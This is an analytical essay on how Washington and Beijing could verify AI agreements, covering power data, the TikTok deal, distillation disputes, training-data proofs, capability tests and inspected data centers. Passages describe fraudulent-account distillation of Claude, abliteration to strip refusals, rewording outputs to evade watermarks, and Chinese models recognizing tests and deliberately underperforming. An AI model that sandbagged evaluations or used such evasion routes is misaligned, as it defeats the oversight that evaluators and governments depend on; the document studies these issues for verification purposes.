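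Chinese authorities already have much of this information. CCTV's *从前10个月全社会用电量“增”透视中国经济向稳向新行 数字经济正成为新引擎* (2026) reported that data centers in Guian, a district in southwestern China, used 3.37 terawatt-hours in the first ten months of 2026, an average of 461 megawatts. Leaving cooling aside, that much power would run about 220,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's Inner Mongolia site, or 650,000 at the efficiency of Google's third building in Omaha.

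Chinese officials also set efficiency targets for data centers. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* describes a goal for large sites to use no more than 1.25 units of electricity for each unit their computing equipment uses. Checking this requires a separate figure for the equipment's electricity use, which Epoch AI tries to estimate from rooftop fans.

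A foreign government sees only the electricity data that Beijing publishes. If officials listed a gigawatt of AI computing as metal smelting, they would misclassify 0.08 percent of China's electricity. At the Huawei site's efficiency, that gigawatt could run almost half a million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the country's official total. Even accurate grid records would miss a site with its own generators and no grid connection, so inspectors would also need to look for such sites.

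### What China could offer

China can export equipment to the United States that generates, stores and distributes electricity. American developers plan to add 86 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2026, 51 percent of it solar and 28 percent battery storage, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, and could also supply transformers, which raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for customers.

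These would be commitments to deliver, and American buyers could count and test the equipment on arrival. Fuel is just as simple to check, as with the coal purchase that the two governments agreed on in September 2026. But some power equipment connects to the internet, and Washington might worry that hidden functions could disrupt the grid, much as Beijing worried about hidden functions in the H20 chip.

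China could also let American companies run their chips in Chinese data centers. Electricity would be cheaper there, and ChinaTalk's figures imply that a 400-megawatt site would cost about $1.6 billion less to build. The companies could easily confirm that they were getting the power. However, Washington would have to let large numbers of advanced chips into China, where Beijing could seize them.

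Monitors could check fairly well whether named sites stayed under a power cap. They could put a sealed meter on each power line into a site and on any generators there. The meters would show how busy the site was but nothing about its models or data, so they would expose few secrets. Without meters, monitors would have to estimate power use from cooling equipment. With Epoch AI's margin of error for such estimates, a site that obeyed a 200-megawatt cap could appear to use 280 megawatts.

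The cap would not stop China from building elsewhere, and China has enough spare capacity to power new sites with little trouble. It also would not limit computing directly, because more efficient chips do more work with the same power. American companies have the more efficient chips, so equal caps would favor the United States and give Beijing good reason to ask for a higher cap for China.

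## Training data: the TikTok arrangement and the dispute over copied model outputs

Training data is much easier to move and hide than chips or power equipment. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At about four bytes per token, that is around 60 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives. Anyone with access to a dataset can copy it, store the copy in any country and train a model on it without the owner seeing any sign of this.

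### What the TikTok deal covers

The two governments have nevertheless approved one large deal that covers data, the TikTok arrangement. TikTok's recommendation algorithm learns from what people watch and chooses videos for each user. The app belonged to ByteDance, a Beijing company, and had about 170 million American users. US officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain these users' data or secretly influence what they saw. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations.

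Internet Governance Project (2025) lists the TikTok sale among the main bargaining points between the United States and China, along with tariffs, semiconductors and rare earths. On January 22, 2026, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations, and President Trump publicly thanked President Xi for approving the deal.

Silver Lake, one of the investors, published the final terms in *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Silver Lake, the American cloud company Oracle and the Emirati firm MGX each hold 15 percent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to hold another 30.1 percent, according to a company memo that Fortune (2025) reported.

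Oracle stores American users' data in its US cloud, where the joint venture retrains the algorithm on that data. Oracle also helps the venture review the app's source code. But ByteDance still owns the underlying algorithm and licenses a copy to the venture, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis. ByteDance's subsidiaries also run advertising, marketing and e-commerce, and Shou Chew, the head of ByteDance's global TikTok business, sits on the venture's board.

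| Term | What Washington could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance owns less than 20 percent | Company records | How much influence ByteDance has through licenses, contracts and shared staff |
| American data stays in Oracle's cloud | Servers and access logs | Where the results of searches go after they leave the cloud |
| The venture retrains the algorithm | Training records at Oracle | Whether the original code has hidden functions |
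| The venture and Oracle review the code | Their reports | Whether anyone can review so much code thoroughly |

Oracle is in an awkward position because it owns 15 percent of the company it inspects, and a serious violation would reduce the value of that investment.

### Why Washington had rejected similar safeguards

Before the sale, TikTok offered to keep American data with Oracle and let Oracle inspect its code. US officials negotiated over the proposal for more than two years, then rejected it. D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court ruling that upheld the 2024 law, gives their reasons. After long technical discussions with Oracle, the officials doubted that it could review the code adequately. They also thought that even after a complete review, China could exert influence through the app's commercial features. Some data would still have gone to China, and the government would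 have had to trust ByteDance to comply.

The officials acknowledged that they had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The judges noted that this might only reflect the government's limited ability to monitor the app.

The 2026 deal improved on the earlier offer by giving control to American investors, who have less reason than ByteDance to hide a violation, but it did not make the code easier to inspect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that earlier security audits had stalled because there was so much code. It also questioned whether the license was legal. Gordon (2026) observed in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement looked a lot like the plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

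### What officials found in 2026

The main official finding came in July 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the venture operates independently of ByteDance and that an older law therefore no longer barred TikTok from government devices. In August the White House budget director lifted the ban (Vought 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

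The Office of Legal Counsel took its facts about security from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, not from an inspection. The letter describes outside audits, but the legal opinion cites no results from them. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, had complained to the venture in May that it had disclosed little about its safeguards in more than four months.

Two investors in competing companies and a former employee give a very different account in a lawsuit asking a federal court to review the deal. In Ballou's *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that the venture has too few engineers to run the app alone and that its inexperienced data scientists write database searches with ByteDance staff, including some in China. They say the results often go back to ByteDance, giving it access to aggregated American data.

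The general counsel's letter and the lawsuit could both be accurate. The letter says that ByteDance staff may not *directly* access or retrieve data from the secure system. The lawsuit alleges that people inside the venture run searches and send out the results. Access logs might show only authorized employees doing their jobs, so an auditor would also have to examine what those employees sent to ByteDance.

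Outsiders can check one of the plaintiffs' claims, that the app stores still list a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app. The listing shows that the companies remain connected, but not who sees the data. According to Vamshidhar and Ligon's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026), the court had not ruled on the allegations by late July, when it sent the government's motion to dismiss to a panel of judges.

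If the case goes ahead, an American court can demand Oracle's records and question the venture's employees under oath, because the servers are in the United States and an American company runs them. It could not do the same with a copy of the data in Beijing. ByteDance, for its part, cannot easily tell whether engineers with access to its licensed algorithm are studying it for another product.

### What American AI companies say about copied outputs

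American AI companies accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves its answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but American companies generally forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

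In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from. The same month, Google reported that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its reasoning. Google did not name a Chinese company.

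Anthropic published the most detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers |
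| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

Anthropic said that the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing, and that data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to trust its counts and its identification of the companies.

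The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. Some of the services that resold access mixed these requests with those of ordinary customers. A strict rule for blocking accounts would also shut out legitimate users.

DeepSeek told reviewers of its *Nature* paper on R1, published in September 2025, that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, which is the central accusation about R1, its best-known model. It said the underlying base model had trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Such training can lead a model to pick up a rival's phrases, or even call itself ChatGPT, without its developer deliberately copying anything. The Chinese government also rejected the accusation when the White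 House repeated it in April 2026.

Even a complete log would show only that a Chinese company had obtained Claude's answers. The company might have used them to compare Claude with its own model, to write software or to train its model. Any training would happen later, on computers that the American company cannot see. Chinese developers of open-weight models can see even less, because an American company can run those models on its own computers and collect outputs without sending the developers any queries.

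### Testing a model for traces of its training data

An investigator might instead look for evidence in the finished model. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than other, similar text. In a membership inference test, an investigator measures how well a model predicts a document and uses the score to judge whether the document was in the training data.

Researchers often measure how well a test identifies training documents by the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random unseen one, which is 50 percent for guessing. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public. Most of the tests barely beat guessing. Most documents had appeared only about once in training, among a vast number of others, so each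 had little effect on the model.

Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many comparison models, some with a given document and some without it, to learn how much difference the document made. Accuracy was still below 70 percent in realistic conditions, for models of up to a billion parameters. Repeating this for a leading model would require training many expensive copies of it.

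An accuracy of 70 percent is much too low to support an accusation. If the scores of seen and unseen documents follow bell curves of equal width, a test with that accuracy, set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unseen documents, would catch only about 6 percent of those in the training data.

Testing a whole dataset works better, because small differences add up. If a test were only 53 percent accurate on a single document, the average gap between 2,000 suspect documents and 2,000 unseen ones would still be more than three times the random error. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) describes a test based on this principle that correctly distinguished training sets from unseen ones.

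A fair comparison set is hard to find. If the unseen documents are newer or cover different subjects, the model may predict them worse for that reason alone. Zhang, Das, Kamath and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an accuser usually cannot calculate the rate of false alarms, because that requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the disputed data.

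A provider can get better evidence by watermarking its model's answers in advance. The model slightly favors certain words according to a secret rule, and another model trained on its answers may pick up the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reports detecting this in an open-weight model when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked, with the odds of a false alarm below one in 100,000. But a developer who expected the test could weaken the signal by having a third model reword every answer before training.

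### Proof of training data

A developer that wanted to prove its compliance could let someone check its records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed an early method for this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The developer records its training data in order, its settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
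2. It commits to these records by handing over cryptographic hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anyone changed the files.
3. The verifier randomly chooses some of the segments between checkpoints and repeats the training on the declared data.
4. If the result differs from the next checkpoint by more than normal computing noise, the records are false.

The verifier can also run a test that needs less computing power. A model predicts text especially well just after training on it, so if a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer says it has just used, the developer may have trained on something else. The three researchers tried their methods mainly on small language models, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The methods caught every attack known from earlier work, but the researchers acknowledged that small additions of data could escape detection.

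Copied outputs could be a very small addition. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 1,000 tokens, together they would equal about 0.1 percent of the training data for DeepSeek's V3. Suppose a developer used them in 0.1 percent of its training segments and hid this. If a verifier repeats *n* random segments, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>n</sup>

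Repeating 100 segments would give a 10 percent chance, and repeating about 3,000 would give a 95 percent chance. If the whole run had 100,000 equal segments, repeating 3,000 would take 3 percent of the original compute. Verifiers could improve these odds by concentrating on the final stages of training, where developers often use such outputs.

Later work has reduced some of the technical problems. Different chips round numbers differently, so an honest rerun of the training may not match the original exactly, and a cheater can hide small changes among these differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, controlled the rounding well enough to reproduce GPT-2's training exactly on different types of Nvidia chips.

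Repeating the training also exposes the data and the model to the verifier, which neither country's leading companies would want. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by letting a developer prove, without revealing the data, that it did the declared training. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, but proving each training step took 15 minutes for an image model with only 10 million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and leading language models are tens of thousands of times larger. The less ambitious alternative is to re-run the declared work inside an inspected site, so that the data never leaves it.

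Neither approach reveals where the data came from. A developer could declare a file of Claude's answers but say its own staff wrote them. Anthropic might recognize exact copies by comparing hashes of the declared text with hashes of its logs, though rewording the answers would defeat this too. The developer could also train a second model without declaring it.

### Which promises about data the two countries could check

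A buyer can count the files in a licensed dataset, sample their quality and train on them. A verifier who controls a named site, or has reliable access to it, can also check that the data is stored there. Inspecting one site cannot confirm that it holds the only copy, so the promise must be that the site holds a copy, or that outsiders can reach the data only through it.

Checking that data has been deleted is much harder than checking where it is stored. According to the D.C. Circuit, former TikTok employees said that its American subsidiary had several times approved sending US data to China. Oracle can control what leaves its servers now, but it cannot find or erase any copies sent earlier. An inspector in Beijing could watch ByteDance wipe a disk and still not know whether someone had already copied the data.

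A promise not to use certain data has the same weakness, even when a company has good commercial or safety reasons to keep it. One example is Moonshot's statement in October 2026 that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Negotiators could replace a ban on training with a ban on access, with Chinese companies agreeing not to open accounts with American AI providers or buy access through resellers. The providers could at least look for violations in their own logs, but each violation they missed could produce a permanent copy.

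The TikTok arrangement would be difficult to extend to AI training data. ByteDance agreed to leave American users' data with an American company, but a Chinese AI developer would have to put its own training data, which is often among its most valuable secrets, on servers that Americans could inspect. Washington would be just as reluctant to let Beijing hold the data used to train the best American models.

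## Model capabilities: what tests of released and unreleased models can show

Outsiders can learn more about a finished model than about its training data, because they can run the model and see what it does. The two governments could therefore agree to limit what models can do, for instance by promising not to build models that can break into computer networks on their own. How well either side could check this depends largely on whether it can run the other side's models.

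### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Moonshot mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed.

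The model's hacking ability rose steadily during this training. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks and measured the effect on hacking ability.

Its test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to run whatever the attacker wants on the target machine. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the older K3's score.

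| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33 percent |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5 percent |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81 percent |

Removing the material raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot argues that the release is acceptable because K3.1 Pro is still less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and because open weights help defenders audit old code.

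### What the published weights let outsiders check

Anyone with enough chips can now run K3.1 Pro privately. A government laboratory can measure how well it hacks and compare it with K3 without revealing the test questions to Moonshot.

The laboratory cannot reproduce Moonshot's own scores, because the company's test is internal. It also cannot test the version that scored 90.5 percent, because Moonshot did not release it. The company's comparison shows that it trained a model that was better at hacking than the one it published, and outsiders cannot tell whether it kept a copy. They could therefore check a promise to publish only restricted models, but not a promise to have no unrestricted ones.

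A model's scores can also differ greatly between tests. K3 wrote working exploits for a third of Moonshot's tasks. But when the American and British governments tested it on 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it wrote none that took full control. K3.1 Pro's 81 percent on Moonshot's test is therefore a poor guide to how it would score on anyone else's.

### How further training could undo the restraint

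Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can remove these refusals, for example by editing the weights to suppress the tendency to refuse, a method called abliteration. Moonshot's approach should be harder to reverse because it weakened the skill itself, so an attacker would have to teach the model what it had not learned.

There is some evidence that the effects of such filtering can last. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that models with about 7 billion parameters, trained on data from which text related to biological weapons had been removed, resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. But that study filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot filtered only later stages. K3.1 Pro also retains most of its hacking ability, so an attacker would have much less to restore.

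The hardware for retraining would be easy to hide. At one byte per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Retraining takes more memory than storing the model does, but even 350 H100s would be a small fraction of the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which a data center becomes easy to spot from above. A government could let its companies publish restricted models while retraining copies for its own use.

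An attacker may be able to run the released model more times instead of retraining it. If all of Moonshot's tasks were equally difficult and each attempt were independent, the released model would solve about 94 percent of them in five attempts, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. But some tasks may be too hard for the released model regardless of the number of attempts.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

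The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has evaluated leading Chinese models since 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains its method in detail. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could neither see the questions nor substitute a different model. CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup for mistakes.

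CAISI then placed GLM-5.2 on a common scale with other models, using a statistical method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

CAISI fits these numbers to the results of many models on many tests, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91 percent of the time.

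Analysts can express the gap in months by finding the American model with the same ability and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a gap of four months.

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, published the results for Kimi K2 Thinking. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) summarizes the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly assessed the newest model in the series, Kimi K3, and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

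| Chinese model | Date of results | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best American models, most clearly in hacking and software engineering |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Solved 40 percent of one set of hacking exercises, against 73.5 percent for the best American model |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About six months behind overall and four in hacking |
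| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but far below the best American models |

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Other estimates of the gap vary widely. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro was 93 days. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI found a shrinking gap in hacking between open-weight and closed models.

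Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations. On a high school math competition, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5. On rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent to Mythos Preview's 80.1, and on writing exploits it scored 21.4 to Mythos Preview's 57.2. The math test is now too easy to separate the two models, so an average over many tests like it would make the countries look almost equal despite the gaps on harder tests.

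CAISI's estimates have weaknesses too. Its scale gives each model a single overall ability, although GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models in hacking than in other work. K3's position rests on one set of 41 tasks. Small changes in setup also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on these tests in CAISI's report and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later.

CAISI's private tests help it catch developers who exaggerate. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a software test that CAISI wrote and never published, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. No developer could have trained on the questions, because they were secret. But the secrecy also prevents Beijing from checking the result, and Beijing has reason to be suspicious because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces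 export controls against China.

### What a series of failures can prove

Tests can prove that a model has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack once, which is enough to show that it can attack a small, weakly defended network if someone directs it and gives it initial access, although the simulation had no active defenders.

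K3's failure to write a full exploit for any of the 41 browser flaws is much weaker evidence of inability. If a model succeeds with probability p in each of n independent runs, the chance that every run fails is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 95 percent confidence, n failures in a row rule out only success rates above

1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Runs, all failures | Success rates ruled out |
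|---|---|
| 41 | Above 7 percent |
| 300 | Above 1 percent |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01 percent |

Even 300 failures in testing don't rule out serious danger, because an attacker can also make many attempts. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. Testing therefore couldn't verify an agreement that simply forbade models "capable of" an attack. To be testable, the agreement would have to name a task, a success rate and a budget.

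Long tests also become expensive. UK AISI and CAISI allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens for each network attack. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 300 full-length runs would cost $30,000, and 30,000 runs would cost $3 million. Governments can afford this for one task, but they might worry about many of a model's abilities.

These limits on the success rate hold only if the tests bring out the model's full ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's math scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. UK AISI has acknowledged that its methods probably slightly underestimate the abilities of open-weight models. K3 may also have needed more than 100 million tokens to finish some of its attacks. To find out what an attacker could achieve, testers should give the model good tools and a high token limit, and retrain it to improve the ability being tested.

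*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and a model that does so may deliberately underperform. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in a report on Chinese models that their behavior can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

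Leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one it called Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5, launched in June. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers both models. Chinese officials could not test Model 2, and they might not have known it existed without the company's disclosure.

The United States can test the best open-weight Chinese models as thoroughly as it likes, but leading American companies rarely publish the weights of their strongest models. Chinese testers would have to use commercial accounts, which the companies can close, and could test the models only with their safeguards on. CAISI tested versions of American models that the public cannot use, with some of those safeguards off. The United States can therefore learn more about China's released models than China can about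 American ones, although China can more easily find American data centers than the United States can find Chinese ones.

Neither government can see the other's unreleased models. Spies might steal one, or an employee might reveal its test scores, but a government could not count on either. To test such a model openly, a government would need the developer's consent, and the test would probably take place in a secure facility where nobody could copy the weights. The developer could still bring a weaker model and hide its strongest one.

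### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

Even a willing company can find it hard to prove its claims to an evaluator in its own country. In October 2026, METR, an American nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

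The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read an internal version with examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government with only the public version would have been too optimistic about that monitoring.

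The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's written report, and Anthropic could have censored or blocked their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a rival government could hardly accept such terms from a company it was checking.

Anthropic gave METR much more private data for a second review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI might rapidly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. However, it thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July, and the additional data was not enough to settle whether they had.

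Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in an earlier METR pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies. So rival companies will accept a common evaluator, at least when it is from their own country and they have some say over what it publishes.

Companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is therefore premature to talk of "verifying" safety. A treaty could cover an easier question, such as whether a model can carry out a particular attack. METR's difficulties do not show that evaluators would fail at that, but evaluators would still need to know that they had been given every relevant model and had tested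 the full capabilities of each.

### Limiting compute instead of ability

Since governments cannot test models they cannot access, many proposals limit the compute used for training. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and monitors can use a site's chips and the time available to estimate how much compute it could supply. But the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as developers find better methods.

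Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the requirement had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. At exactly threefold,

effective compute = actual compute × 3<sup>years</sup>

A fixed limit would therefore allow nine times as much effective training after two years. The researchers put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, so the multiple could be anywhere from 3 to 28. A newer analysis, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated somewhat faster annual progress.

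Algorithmic progress may be slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the most important improvements help large runs much more than small ones. A secret project on a few thousand chips would then be less dangerous than the average rate of progress implies, but a run just below a high threshold would still get most of the benefit.

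Training an existing model further can be another way around a compute threshold, because a rule that counted each training run separately could miss the combined total. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro this way, raising the score on the hacking test from 33 to 90.5 percent. The company has not said how much compute it used, so outsiders cannot tell which thresholds the model would have crossed. Distillation from a stronger model can also make a model more capable than its training compute alone would suggest.

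A limit on training compute would not count the compute used to run a finished model, but users can get better results by using more of it. They can let the model reason for longer, or run it many times and keep the best result. If K3's true success rate on the simulated network were one in ten, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. However, ten attempts are too few to establish that rate, and repeated failures on a real network might alert its defenders.

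### Lowering the threshold over time

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that governments can lower them as methods improve. If efficiency tripled each year, an initial limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have to fall to a ninth of its previous level every two years to keep the same effect. The last column shows how long a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would take to reach each limit.

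| Years after the agreement | Limit with the same effect | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | About 8 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | About 11 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 5 weeks |

The reply holds as long as monitors can detect runs near the limit. At first, they could focus on very large data centers. Four years later, a site barely large enough for satellites to recognize could break the limit in just over a month. Monitors would also have to check many more companies doing ordinary work.

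The two governments would also have to agree on how fast to lower the limit. Tests of published models could help by showing how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute. But companies keep their best methods secret, so these tests would reveal some improvements late. If negotiators assumed a threefold annual gain and the real one was sixfold, after four years the limit would allow 16 times as much effective training as they intended.

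## Inspected data centers: proposals for checking how chips are used

A government that cannot see the other country's training data or unreleased models could ask to monitor the chips that process them. If inspectors could find out how those chips had been used, they could check some promises about data and models that nobody can check today.

Three research groups have proposed ways to check how chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at the research organization RAND, covers rules on work that uses thousands of chips for months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a report led from Oxford, compares the kinds of agreement that governments could verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how governments could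 locate chips, rule out large training runs and confirm the results of model tests.

Baker and colleagues break the task into four questions: whether the declared work ran as the operator described it, whether it followed the rules, whether the site did any other work, and whether the country has other sites. A cheater will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false records but only 30 percent of hidden sites, a careful cheater would build a hidden site and face a 30 percent chance of detection.

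### Checking one data center step by step

Combined, the proposals would work roughly like this:

1. The operator declares every AI chip at the site, and inspectors count them.
2. Inspectors look for hidden rooms and cables, seal the servers and install cameras.
3. Devices on the network cables record traffic, and meters record power use.
4. The operator stores its code, data and checkpoints, and gives the inspectors only cryptographic hashes of them.
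5. The inspectors choose random segments of work. The operator sends the full records of those segments to a facility that both sides trust, where computers compare them with the hashes and run the work again.
6. Computers at the facility also test whether the work followed the rules, for example by searching the training data or testing the model.
7. The facility tells the inspectors only whether the operator kept the rules.

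The declaration in step 1 has a nuclear precedent. States give the International Atomic Energy Agency itemized lists of their nuclear material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes similar confidential lists of chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the idea as hard to carry out because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Washington and Beijing could avoid this problem by each requiring the lists from its own companies.

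Hashing the records in step 4 could slow down training, because a large model has so many numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the AI chips hash many small chunks at the same time and an ordinary processor then hashes the results together.

### Re-running a random sample

As in the method that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud designed for training data, inspectors would re-run only a random sample of the work. Suppose that 300 segments of work break the rule, and that each segment has a 1 percent chance of selection. The chance of catching at least one is

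1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent

| Segments that break the rule | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 30 | 26 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9 percent |

Inspectors would have to re-run more of the work to catch smaller violations. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation of only 30 segments, they would have to re-run about 9.5 percent of all the work. Baker and colleagues therefore expect their methods to work for a rule that covers 90 percent of a model's training data, but not necessarily for one that covers all of it.

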